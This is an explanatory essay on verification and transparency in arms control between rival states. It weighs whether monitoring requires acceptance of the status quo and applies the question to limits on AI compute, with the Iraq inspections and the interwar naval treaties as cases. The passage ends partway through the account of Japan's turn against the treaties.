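# Verification and transparency between rivals who dispute capabilities and rules

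## What rivals can dispute, and what verification can tell them

Rival states sometimes agree to limit the weapons or technology they hold, and each then needs to know whether the other is complying. Inspectors, satellites, data exchanges and hotlines all help with this. It is less clear how much they can do when the rivals disagree about who holds what, how much each should hold, or whose rules apply. Suppose two countries negotiate a cap on the computing power each may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the cap leaves the country now ahead with more than the country now behind. The negotiators ask the country behind to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Its government may have nothing to hide and still object, because the inspectors would be checking that it stays behind. Should it agree? If it does, how useful would the inspectors' findings be to either side?

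The idea that enemies might cooperate on such matters took its modern form around 1960. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as "all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it occurs, and reduce the political and economic burden of preparing for it. The definition does not require the two sides to like or trust each other.

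Arms control does not require fewer weapons. Schelling's *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) starts by observing that preparing for war, and even fighting one, is not a zero-sum game. Both sides can lose from the same event, such as an accidental war, so both can gain by preventing it. Schelling added that by some measures the level of armament might not fall. If two states agree to replace exposed missiles with well-protected ones, and this removes a reason to shoot first, they have practised arms control in this sense, regardless of how many missiles they have.

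### What each tool can establish

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a commitment. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines it similarly and adds that verification detects violations, deters them, and lets compliant parties demonstrate their compliance. Some evidence comes from the inspected party's declarations and from visits it permits. Some comes from unilateral monitoring, such as satellite observation or espionage, which does not need the observed party's consent. Treaties call the lawful forms of unilateral monitoring "national technical means."

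A state must have an obligation before anyone can verify that it complies. In 2022 and 2023, experts from 25 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, met as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023). They noted that there was no internationally agreed definition of nuclear disarmament verification, wrote a working one for their own use, and agreed that any such system will always depend on a specific treaty, agreement or arrangement. They could not agree whether it should cover the missiles and aircraft that deliver warheads. UNIDIR concludes that a verification system cannot legally verify the compliance of a state that never joined the treaty. Other governments can photograph that state's bases, but the photographs cannot show a breach of a treaty it didn't join. However, a panel of government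 experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) pointed out that obligations can also come from decisions of bodies such as the Security Council, which can bind a state that did not vote for them.

According to UNIDIR, complete certainty is neither possible nor necessary, and a verification system should be judged by whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for action. This test addresses the danger of breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond an agreed limit. The time in which the other side can still respond to a discovered breakout is called the response window, and evidence that arrives later may be accurate but of little use. Enemies need the strongest evidence but are the least willing to supply it, because proof of compliance can reveal information that endangers the monitored party. This problem is called the transparency–security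 trade-off. Reciprocity makes it harder, since a government that wants deep access to its rival's sites normally has to grant the same access to its own.

Even good evidence does not settle whether a state has complied or what happens if it has not. An international agency may carry out the inspections, but the United Nations panel of 2007 left the ultimate responsibility for judging compliance with the states party to the agreement, so two governments can read the same inspection report and reach opposite conclusions. The panel also held that verification deters only if clear and assured consequences follow a violation, and inspections do little to deter a government that does not mind getting caught.

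Transparency is broader than verification. It means making information about capabilities or conduct available to others, whether or not a commitment exists. A government that publishes its defence budget is transparent about it even if no treaty caps the budget. Verification needs some of this openness, and the European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* holds that nobody can verify nuclear disarmament without it. But governments choose what they publish, so a rival still has to find out by other means whether the figures are right and whether anything is missing.

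A confidence-building measure is a step such as notification, data exchange or a hotline that reduces misreading without limiting capabilities. *Military confidence building measures*, a page from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), says the purpose is to prevent misperception, miscalculation and escalation. If an army announces a week ahead that it will move 20,000 troops to a training ground near the border, the neighbour has less reason to mistake the movement for an invasion. The announcement does not reduce the number of troops, and the exercise could still be cover for an attack. The European term "confidence- and security-building measures" is slightly broader because it also covers some constraints on military activity, as UNIDIR records.

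### One treaty and three disputes

Under a hypothetical treaty, State A may hold 10 units of a weapon, State B may hold 6, and both must admit inspectors. The status quo is the present distribution of 10 and 6, together with the rules that sustain it. A and B can disagree about what each has, what each should have, and the rules.

A dispute over measurement is a disagreement about who has what. For example, A's intelligence service believes that B has 8 units, and B insists it has 6. Inspectors can help because the dispute is about a fact, which a good enough count settles. The accuracy of the count depends on access and time. Suppose B has 20 sites that could hold units, has hidden two extra units at one of them, and must open 5 randomly chosen sites every three months. The first round has a 25 per cent chance of including the site with the hidden units. Over four rounds, with a fresh draw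 each time, the chance of including it at least once is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent.

UNIDIR holds that a verification system well short of perfect can still deter, because B cannot know which round will expose it. Whether a 68 per cent chance of detection in a year is enough depends on how long A has to respond. If B needs two years to train crews for the extra units, A has time to find them and react. If the units could decide a war next month, the relevant figure is the 25 per cent chance of detection in a single round. The calculation also assumes that the list of 20 sites is complete. A limit of 6 is harder to check than a ban, because an inspector who sees a unit must establish that it is not the seventh, whereas under a ban any unit proves a violation.

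A dispute over shares is a disagreement about how much each party should be allowed to have. If inspectors count 10 units for A and 6 for B, and both governments believe the count, B can still argue that it should have 10 as well. The inspectors can't settle this, because B is objecting to the numbers they have just confirmed, and more thorough inspection would only hold B more firmly to 6. Arguments about shares do sometimes rest on facts, however. If B accepted 6 on the understanding that A would stop at 10, and inspectors find 12 units in A's depots, B has a new case for more, whereas a count of 10 would leave the argument about fairness unchanged.

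B may also doubt A's motives for proposing such a ratio. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three purposes and notes that governments often pursue several in one agreement. Disarmament is meant to shrink arsenals and the interests that benefit from them. Governments that seek stability try to limit the weapons that reward a first strike. Those that seek advantage believe some states are more likely than others to start wars, and try to hold those states to stricter limits. A may sincerely think that a ratio of 10 to 6 keeps the peace, while B may think that A wants to stay ahead, and both can be right.

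A dispute over rules is a disagreement about which rules bind, who may write them and who may enforce them. Suppose a new government in B declares the treaty void because A drafted it and a regime that A had installed signed it. A asks for the inspection due this spring. If B admits the inspectors, it acts as a party to the treaty, and A can later cite the visit as evidence that B accepted the limit. B therefore has a reason to refuse even if it holds exactly 6 units and would lose nothing by showing them. But governments that take part in verification reluctantly, or not at all, may arouse suspicion, as the United Nations panel of 2007 warned. When B refuses, A starts to wonder whether B has 8. The dispute over rules has now led to a dispute over measurement, and B will not accept the inspection that could settle it.

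Consent of this kind is inferred, and whether a single visit is enough to infer it depends on the treaty and on what B said at the time. B could admit the inspectors while stating in writing that the visit does not affect its legal position, and A could accept that statement to get the count. A could also count by satellite, which requires no consent from B and so implies none, or B could publish its own figure outside the treaty. Either would give A weaker evidence than a visit.

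A state can dispute its share of capabilities without disputing the rules, or the reverse. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power*, objected to placing every state on one line, from supporters of the international system to those who would overturn it, because this blurs the wish to change the military balance with the wish to change other parts of the order. B might want 10 units under the treaty as it stands, or it might be content with 6 but object to A's control over the choice of inspectors.

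### Bargaining, cheating and force

Even if A knows that B rejects the status quo, A does not know what B will do about it. Krickovic's *Revisionism revisited* (2022) sorts revisionist states, those that want to change the status quo, by the scope of their aims and the means they are willing to use. He thought that recent typologies had neglected the means. The means matter a great deal to an inspector. Suppose B wants 8 units.

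If B bargains, it keeps to 6 units, passes every inspection and asks for 8 at the next review conference, perhaps offering something in return. Verification helps B here, since a clean record is useful in a negotiation. If B cheats, it builds the seventh and eighth units in secret, which inspectors could detect. If B means to use force, it may not need to cheat. It can pass every inspection and attack with the 6 units it has, or announce that it is leaving the treaty and build the rest openly.

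Until B breaks the limit or attacks, the inspection reports look the same in all these cases. Multilateral verification is based on capabilities, not intentions, according to UNIDIR, and a state already in breach may even try to use the process to be declared compliant. A violation does not show what B intends either. The United Nations panel of 2007 distinguished deliberate violations from inadvertent ones, in which a government misreads or does not fully know its obligations, and recommended advice and help for the latter. So when inspectors find 7 units where the treaty allows 6, someone still has to judge why B has the extra one. A will probably judge by what it already thinks of B, and between enemies even a small or unintended violation can look dangerous.

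### What there is to count in AI

Everyone knows what a unit is in the invented treaty, but AI has no agreed unit. The rivalry between the United States and China over AI involves several things that a government might try to count or control.

Compute is the easiest of them to count. It consists of the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a model at the frontier in spring can be well behind it by winter.

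Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others release models with open weights, which anybody can download, run and modify, and nobody can then say how many copies exist. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer with fewer chips can use it to acquire some of a stronger model's abilities without having that model's weights.

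Export controls are laws that ban the sale of particular goods abroad or require a licence for it. In AI, they mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. They don't need the agreement of the country that wants to buy. The United Nations panel of 2007 called export controls increasingly important for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It also warned, in terms that fit chips well, that violations involving such goods may go undetected, or that investigators may be unable to confirm that what they found was illicit.

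"10 and 6" could therefore refer to chips, the number of frontier models, or scores on a test of what the models can do, and the ratio may differ for each. A country might have six-tenths of its rival's compute and nine-tenths of its rival's test scores. Two governments that chose different measures would then disagree over measurement before any inspections began.

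## Whether verification requires acceptance of the status quo

Suppose B keeps to its 6 units and passes every inspection but still resents the treaty. Some writers on arms control think the treaty will eventually fail, because verification works only between states that broadly accept the status quo. Others think B's wishes make little difference as long as A can see what B builds. A third view is that A distrusted B from the start and proposed the treaty to keep B behind.

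### The case for a precondition

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, made the classic argument for acceptance in *Security Regimes* (1982). He defined a security regime as a set of rules and expectations under which states restrain themselves because they believe others will do the same, and he named four conditions for one to form. The great powers must want a regulated order, which means they must be reasonably satisfied with the status quo and any changes they can obtain without all-out war or the threat of it. Each must believe that the others also value mutual security and cooperation. None may believe that expansion is the best way to protect itself. All must regard both war and pursuing security on their own as costly.

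Jervis's conditions allow for some discontent. If B wants 8 units but will settle for what it can get at the next review conference, it is satisfied enough to meet them. But states can also fail the conditions because they misjudge each other. Two governments may both be content with what they have, but if each suspects the other of wanting more, neither will expect its restraint to be reciprocated. Evidence about weapons can help only indirectly, since an arsenal is a rough guide to its owner's aims. A government that does not want its neighbour's land may still fail the conditions if its generals think that only a buffer zone across the border will keep the country safe.

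In *Arms Control and World Order*, the Norwegian researcher Sverre Lodgaard (2020) set a narrower condition for confidence-building measures. He argued that transparency inspires confidence by making conduct predictable, but only if no party intends to change the territorial status quo by military means. In the case of the announced movement of 20,000 troops, a neighbour that thinks the army wants one of its provinces learns from an accurate announcement only where the invasion force will be. Lodgaard thought that Cold War Europe had seemed to meet the condition, because relations returned to normal after each crisis, but that Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory in 2014 put an end to this. He also named Kashmir and the East and South China Seas as places where territorial conflicts obstruct such measures.

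A government that wants to rewrite trade rules, or to have more say in international bodies, can still meet Lodgaard's condition. He did not rule out regular political dialogue even where territorial conflicts persist. He also thought that cooperation and politics affect each other. Better relations between East and West made the confidence-building measures of 1986 possible, and those measures then improved relations further. If so, governments that wait for good relations before cooperating give up one way of improving them. Four years later he was gloomier, writing in *Preparations for Nuclear War-Fighting and the Demise of Arms Control* (Lodgaard, 2024) that arms control had assumed an effort to stabilise relations between big powers and avoid a war nobody wanted, and that revisionist powers in Europe and East Asia now defied stability.

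David Trachtenberg, a former US deputy under secretary of defense for policy, made the argument most bluntly in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025). He argued that the United States wants stability to preserve the order it built after the Second World War, while China and Russia want to replace that order. Because their military build-ups serve this aim, they will not accept meaningful limits on them. In his view, more transparency about weapons would not help, because it would not change what either government wants. He quoted the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States, for example, does not need a treaty with Britain or France. Trachtenberg still favoured talking to both rivals, but he warned against turning the talks into negotiations and thought they might well expose more disagreement than they removed.

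Trachtenberg claims that rivals of this kind cannot reach agreements, and separately that any agreements they do reach will not serve American security. His historical evidence bears mainly on the second claim. In his account, the Soviet Union signed treaties to gain an edge, cheated on several, and built up its offensive missiles after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But it did sign them, even though he thinks it never shared the American idea of stability. His evidence about present aims can also be read in more than one way. He can point to hostile statements by Russian leaders as well as to new weapons, but a government that armed out of fear would buy many of the same weapons.

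*The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, a paper from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, proposes testing rivals' intentions through overtures "in word and deed" as the first step toward restraint. One of its questions is whether China would refrain from using force to change the status quo with Taiwan as long as Taiwan does not assert its independence. If so, China would meet Lodgaard's condition for the time being, even though it rejects Taiwan's present position.

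### When a state is dissatisfied

These arguments depend heavily on the word "satisfied", which can mean anything from contentment to grudging patience. Robert Powell, who used game theory to study bargaining between states, defined it precisely in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). Two states divide something worth 1, and one holds a share q. If that state goes to war, it wins everything with probability p and suffers a loss c whether it wins or not, so it can expect p − c from fighting. It is dissatisfied when p − c is greater than q.

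For example, a state that holds a 0.30 share has a 0.45 chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.05. Fighting is worth 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 to it, which exceeds 0.30, so it is dissatisfied. A share of 0.40 would remove the motive. The other state would then keep 0.60. If war would also cost it 0.05, it could expect only 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 from fighting, so it should prefer the concession. If the two states agree about p, at most one can be dissatisfied at a time, because their shares add up to 1 and the values they expect from war add up to less.

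A state can want more without being dissatisfied in this sense. With a share of 0.40, it may keep asking for 0.50 for decades and never have reason to fight for it. But satisfaction can be temporary. If the state arms and its chance of winning rises to 0.60, fighting becomes worth 0.55, which is more than its share of 0.40.

Information can change the answer too. Suppose the dissatisfied state has overestimated itself, and an accurate comparison of forces would put its chance of winning at 0.30. Fighting would then be worth 0.25, less than the 0.30 share it already holds. Better measurement would have removed a dispute over shares that looked as if it could lead to war. It could also create such a dispute if it showed that the rival was weaker than anyone had thought.

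### Why monitoring might make aims irrelevant

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why two states arm when they could, in principle, agree on the division that an arms race would produce and save the money. They find the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can let its rival inspect its arms. With enough monitoring, the rival would detect cheating immediately and respond, and "it does not matter whether either side has revisionist interests." Jervis's first condition would then be unnecessary.

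The argument is modelled as a game between A, which monitors, and B, which might arm. In each of many short periods, A either takes some costly action against B, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a division of whatever they dispute. B decides whether to admit monitors, then accepts or rejects the offer. If B accepts, it chooses whether to invest secretly in arms at a cost k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, in which case B is newly armed and both sides know it. If the investment fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted monitors. Both sides discount the next period slightly, by a factor δ.

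Without a deal, B invests in new arms because they would force A to make better offers. A either tolerates this or acts to stop it, and the two sides together lose something either way. B also keeps monitors out, even though A already expects it to arm. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman showed that B does this because monitors would learn things that help A in a conflict. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of guilt, since in this model B would refuse even with no secret about arming to keep.

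In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A rewards it with better offers, which both can afford because they avoid the costs of arming and conflict. If A catches B cheating, the reward stops. Coe and Vaynman call it a closed deal when A relies on unilateral monitoring alone, and an open deal when B also cooperates by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting information. In a closed deal, B will comply if

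δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

S is the surplus, the total the two sides save by having a deal. W is what B could expect once newly armed, and V is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. The left side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of the attempt.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, S is 2 and k is 0.1. With this δ, the disputed good is worth 20 over the whole game, so a surplus of 2 means that conflict would destroy a tenth of it. The left side of the condition is 0.19 + 1.71τ. If arming would gain B 8, the right side is −0.1 + 0.095 × 8 = 0.66, and A needs a detection probability of about 0.27 per period. If arming would gain B 12, the right side rises to 1.04 and A needs about 0.50.

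A has only a 0.27 probability of detecting cheating in any one period, but B would have to escape detection repeatedly. If B cheated for five periods and every attempt to arm failed, A would have nearly an 80 per cent chance of noticing at least once. This repetition deters B, as it did with the random visits to B's 20 sites.

Coe and Vaynman's condition has no separate term for dissatisfaction, so it is an interpretation to read the larger gain as dissatisfaction on the grounds that a state unhappy with its share has more use for new arms. B's gain could also rise from 8 to 12 because somebody invented a better weapon. The calculation also holds S fixed at 2. If the more hostile rivalry would also lead to a more destructive conflict, and S were 3, a gain of 12 would need a detection probability of only about 0.29. A bitter rivalry can therefore need hardly more monitoring than a mild one,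 provided that both sides have more to lose. Even with S fixed, the larger gain makes a deal harder to monitor but does not make it impossible.

Coe and Vaynman call the minimum monitoring an agreement needs the transparency requirement. It depends on what the two sides want to limit and how strict the limit is. Warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods, so a rival can often watch them from outside, while cyber weapons are much harder to tell apart from ordinary software. A technically capable state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because one hidden weapon changes the balance of power less. This holds even though a ban makes each sighting easier to interpret.

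If monitoring had no side effects, the two sides could always make a deal, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. B could accept enough monitoring that A would be sure to detect any arming at once. A would then be no worse placed to respond than without a deal, and both would have saved money in the meantime. In the model this is true even if A responds slowly, provided the deal has not made A slower. A government that had closed its weapons factories because it relied on the treaty would start its response later than one that had kept arming. The model also assumes that B can do only a modest amount of arming in one period, which is a stronger assumption where the time available to respond may shrink, as with limits on AI development.

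### When inspections are too dangerous to admit

Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also see its layout, its guards and the condition of its other equipment. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, an open deal must meet a second requirement, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. What A learns must not give it so large an advantage that it would rather attack B, or start arming, than keep the deal.

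The same numbers show how it can prevent a deal. Suppose conflict is worth 13 to A and 5 to B while B is closed, and 13 to B once B is newly armed, a gain of 8 from arming. After admitting inspectors, B could always expel them and begin to arm, which would be worth about 5.7 to B. Any deal must therefore leave B with at least 5.7 of the 20, and A with at most 14.3.

Suppose that B admits inspectors who would detect cheating with a probability of 0.40 per period, and that what they learn raises the value of conflict to A by 1 and lowers its value to B by 1. Conflict is now worth 14 to A, which is below 14.3, so a deal is still possible. A must receive more to prefer peace, which leaves less to reward B. The detection probability needed to deter B from cheating therefore rises from 0.27 to about 0.33, which is still below the inspectors' 0.40.

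If the same inspections shift 2 to A, conflict is worth 15 to A, and no division of 20 can give A 15 and B 5.7. The inspections would still detect enough to keep B honest, which now requires about 0.39, but B can't safely allow them. B could offer less intrusive inspections, but these would also detect less. In general, no open deal exists when the least monitoring that will reassure A exceeds the most that B can safely allow.

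Much depends on what inspectors would see besides the banned activity. Coe and Vaynman compared a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise, but a state could assemble weapons quickly at any of its many military bases. Inspectors checking for assembly would therefore have to visit bases full of unrelated secrets. The type of state also matters, because inspectors add little to what a rival already knows about a country with a free press and privately owned factories, but could learn a great deal in one whose army runs the factories and whose government hides the state of its economy.

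Coe and Vaynman suggested some ways to reduce the problem. A third party could inspect B and report only whether it complies, if A trusts the inspector to report violations and B trusts it to keep everything else secret. Better sensors could let A monitor B from outside. States with generally open societies should also find it easier to make deals with each other.

The security requirement brings back a kind of acceptance, this time on A's part. In the model, B can dislike its share, but it must believe that A will leave it alone after inspecting it. The model is also of little help with disputes over rules, because A and B bargain only over how to divide something, and A can always try a more generous offer. If B objects to A's right to make offers at all, a larger share may not settle the dispute.

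### Arms control as a way to stay ahead

*The Purposes of Arms Control* describes governments that seek advantage through arms control. They want to deny weapons technology to dangerous states and keep a favourable balance for "trustworthy, status quo countries." Writers on both sides of this argument tend to treat distrust as an obstacle, but these governments treat it as a reason to negotiate. They would want to bring B under a limit because B rejects the status quo.

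B might agree because it expects to lose the race anyway. If it thinks that years of expensive building would leave it with 6 units to A's 10, a treaty with those numbers saves it the expense. If it thinks it could catch up, signing would mean giving up a better outcome, and A would have to offer something else in return. Coe and Vaynman made a similar argument about the side that is ahead. They wrote that even people who believe in nuclear superiority should prefer to achieve it at the lowest possible cost, so wanting an advantage is not enough to rule out a deal.

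This works as long as both sides expect roughly the same outcome from a race. If B's economy grows or its engineers find a cheaper way to build, the ratio that used to save it money begins to constrain it. Accurate inspections might cause the disagreement sooner if they show B that A is weaker than B had assumed.

### A comparison of nuclear rivals

Jervis and Trachtenberg claim that acceptance of the status quo is necessary for arms control. One clear case of rivals agreeing on arms control without accepting the status quo would refute this claim. If acceptance only makes agreement more likely, such cases are to be expected.

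In *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of New Mexico, Bonin (2016) used qualitative comparative analysis. This method looks for conditions, or combinations of conditions, that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. In the version he used, a condition can hold to a degree instead of being just present or absent. He compared seven pairs of nuclear rivals since 1949: the United States with the Soviet Union, Russia and China; China with the Soviet Union and Russia; and India with Pakistan and China. In each pair, both states had tested a nuclear device and posed a nuclear threat to each other. The outcomes he studied were confidence-building measures, limits on weapons and reductions in weapons. He also examined the United States and Russia, India and Pakistan, and the United States and China more closely.

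Bonin found that the balance of forces affected whether rivals agreed to arms control, but that it interacted with the level of military hostility and with whether the two governments thought alike about what nuclear weapons are for. He compared their thinking partly through their policies on using nuclear weapons first. Older theories of deterrence suggested that rivals would agree when each felt secure in its ability to retaliate. But two rivals with balanced arsenals might still fail to agree if one planned for limited nuclear strikes and the other expected any nuclear use to destroy both countries.

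Bonin's conditions do not include satisfaction with the status quo. The closest is hostility, but hostility and dissatisfaction do not always occur together. A state that is dissatisfied in Powell's sense may stay quiet for years while it builds up its forces, and two satisfied states may clash repeatedly over patrols. Bonin's results therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim that verification requires acceptance of the status quo. They do suggest that rivals need to share some ideas about the weapons, which they might do without agreeing about the wider order. The results also rest on only seven pairs, six of which include the United States or China.

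Bonin also reviewed statistical work by Vally Koubi on whether tensions must fall before states reach arms control agreements. Koubi found that the United States and the Soviet Union were unlikely to reach agreements during serious hostilities, but that agreements across a wider set of treaties often followed periods of heightened dispute. Bonin did not consider the wider finding conclusive, because the sample was limited and mixed nuclear with conventional weapons. Still, the finding fits poorly with the idea that rivals must be on good terms before they can agree.

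His review also cites George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson, who described arms races as different kinds of game. Their distinction better captures the disagreement between Trachtenberg and Coe and Vaynman. In a prisoner's dilemma, both states would rather stop than go on racing, but each fears being the only one to stop. Verification helps with that fear. In a deadlock, at least one state prefers to keep arming whatever the other does, so there is no promise to verify. Trachtenberg in effect describes a deadlock. Coe and Vaynman would reply that A can end a deadlock by offering B enough to make restraint worthwhile. This is plausible when the dispute is about money or territory that A can spare, but less so when B wants A's position as the leading power, which A is unlikely to offer.

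### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and created a commission, UNSCOM, to inspect the country. Iraq had just lost the war and had little choice about the terms. The Council kept economic sanctions in force while it waited for proof that Iraq had disarmed.

We now know that Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons in 2003, when the United States invaded to end the programmes. Coe and Vaynman asked why the two governments had not made a deal to avoid the war. Their evidence on the inspections comes largely from Gregory Koblentz's *Saddam versus the Inspectors* (2018).

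A closed deal with Iraq was not possible. Iraq had already possessed chemical and biological weapons and had come close to a nuclear one. It still had the people who knew how to make them, and it planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards Iraq kept hiding parts of it, along with most of its biological programme. The discovery owed much to luck, because it came only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel. The United States therefore had good reason to think that it would not detect cheating from outside the country.

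The inspections that could have reassured the United States were dangerous to Saddam because it was running a covert campaign to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, so an inspector who questioned its staff about weapons could hardly avoid learning how they protected him.

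Iraq's behaviour fits this explanation. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to sites of this kind. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials drew the more obvious conclusion that Iraq was obstructing the inspectors because it had weapons to hide, although some of their own analysts pointed to the regime's fear for its safety. By 2002 the American judgment that Iraq's weapons programmes continued rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was known to be good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence counted for little.

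Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman disagreed, pointing out that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, settled the question at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Its success shows that inspectors with enough access could settle the question, but they might need as much access as an occupation provides.

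The Iraqi case supports the idea of a trade-off better than the claim that aims do not matter. Iraq's aims mattered because its plan to resume its weapons programmes would have made any promise of restraint hard to believe without constant inspection. American aims mattered at least as much. Coe and Vaynman treated the attempts to overthrow Saddam as largely a means of ending those programmes. If they were right, a sufficiently reliable deal might have ended the attempts. If American leaders wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found, he had little to gain by satisfying the inspectors, and the obstacle was the American refusal to accept his regime. The inspection record alone does not settle which was true.

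Iraq also shows that a state can disarm without reassuring its rival. It gave up its weapons under sanctions and inspection, whatever the exact contribution of each, but failed to convince the United States that it had done so. The dispute over whether it still had them continued for years after they were gone.

### What each view predicts

If Jervis, Lodgaard and Trachtenberg are right, agreements should follow an improvement in relations and break down when a major party turns against the wider order, even if everyone can still see who is complying. An agreement that lasted many years between governments with openly incompatible aims would be evidence against their view. If Lodgaard's narrower condition holds, confidence-building measures should also be least effective where one side wants territory that the other holds, which makes India and Pakistan a hard test for such measures.

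Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that rivals will limit whatever they can watch from outside, and will accept inspections only at places that hold few other secrets, whatever they think of the status quo. An agreement that collapsed while monitoring worked and revealed nothing dangerous would count against the theory. The interwar naval treaties may be such a case. Coe and Vaynman used them as an example of limits that spies could check, but a footnote attributed the treaties' end to political change in Germany and Japan. The treaties on American and Soviet missiles should fit the theory better, since new satellites and safer inspection methods came before several of them. For AI, the theory suggests looking at how much a rival could learn about a data centre from outside, and what else an inspector would see inside.

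People who see arms control as a search for advantage should expect disputes over ratios, proposals aimed at the other side's main strengths, and waning interest from a country that is catching up in limits it once accepted. Bonin's findings suggest instead that arms control depends on rivals having roughly balanced forces and similar ideas about what their weapons are for. The United States and China did not have this combination in nuclear weapons when he wrote. Chip export controls are a special case because the United States can impose them without China's agreement. China has made no promise under them that anyone could verify, and it has strong reasons to look for ways around them.

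## Japan and the naval treaties, 1921–1938

Between November 1921 and February 1922, the five main naval powers met in Washington and agreed on a ratio much like the one between State A and State B. The ratio covered capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which governments then judged a navy's strength. Japan accepted a smaller share than Britain or the United States, kept to it for nearly fifteen years, and then let it lapse. In February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan only to state what it was building, and Japan refused.

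### The ratio and the bases

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio between the American, British and Japanese totals was 5:5:3. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. All five powers gave up their building programmes and could build new capital ships only to replace old ones. The treaty therefore froze an existing lead, and a common objection to limits on AI development is that they would do the same.

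Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, still thought the treaty a good bargain. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, making it less of a threat to Japan. But he may have overestimated the fleet Japan would have faced without a treaty. Congress might never have paid to complete the large programme it had approved in 1916, and Japan could then have ended up with well over three-fifths of American strength.

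In Article XIX, the United States, the British Empire and Japan also agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific as they were. The Americans could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, so a fleet sailing west from Hawaii would have had no well-defended base near Japan. In *Japan's Naval Threat*, the New Zealand Herald (1938) argued that this was worth more to Japan than freedom to build ships, and claimed that the treaties had given Japan complete security in its own and adjacent waters.

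Many Japanese officers disagreed, because they had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. The ten-point difference mattered so much to them because their planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.67 times as strong as the Japanese if Japan had 60 per cent, which was enough to attack, but only 1.43 times as strong if Japan had 70 per cent. The rule was crude and took no account of the missing American bases.

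### Limits without inspectors

The treaty did not provide for inspections, so it was what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Spies could follow construction because shipyards usually built capital ships in the open and took years to build each one. The British Admiralty said in 1932 that there could be no real doubt about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could not measure small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty considered these marginal. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the treaties' weight limits, but no government withdrew because of it.

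American officials also feared that the United States would reveal more than it learned through inspections, and in particular that the Japanese would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The limits on capital ships worked while they lasted. Britain began two battleships in December 1922, as the treaty allowed. After that, neither Britain, the United States nor Japan laid down another before 1937. Competition moved to cruisers, which the Washington treaty limited in size but not in number. In April 1930 the same three powers signed the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* in London, agreeing to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. The treaty also barred its members from laying down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936.

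### How Japan turned against the ratio

The London treaty started a quarrel in Japan, and support for naval limits there never recovered. By the navy's own figures, the terms were close to what it had asked for. It had demanded 70 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers. The delegates settled on about 60 per cent, but the United States promised to build slowly enough that Japan would stay near 70 per cent until the treaty expired in 1936. Japan also obtained 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines.

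Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the compromise over the objections of Katō Kanji, the chief of the Naval General Staff. His opponents turned the dispute with other countries over fleet shares into one over Japan's own rules, arguing that the emperor commanded the armed forces on the advice of the general staffs and that a civilian cabinet had no right to settle the size of the fleet. Katō resigned. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following year. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced leading supporters of the treaties into retirement.

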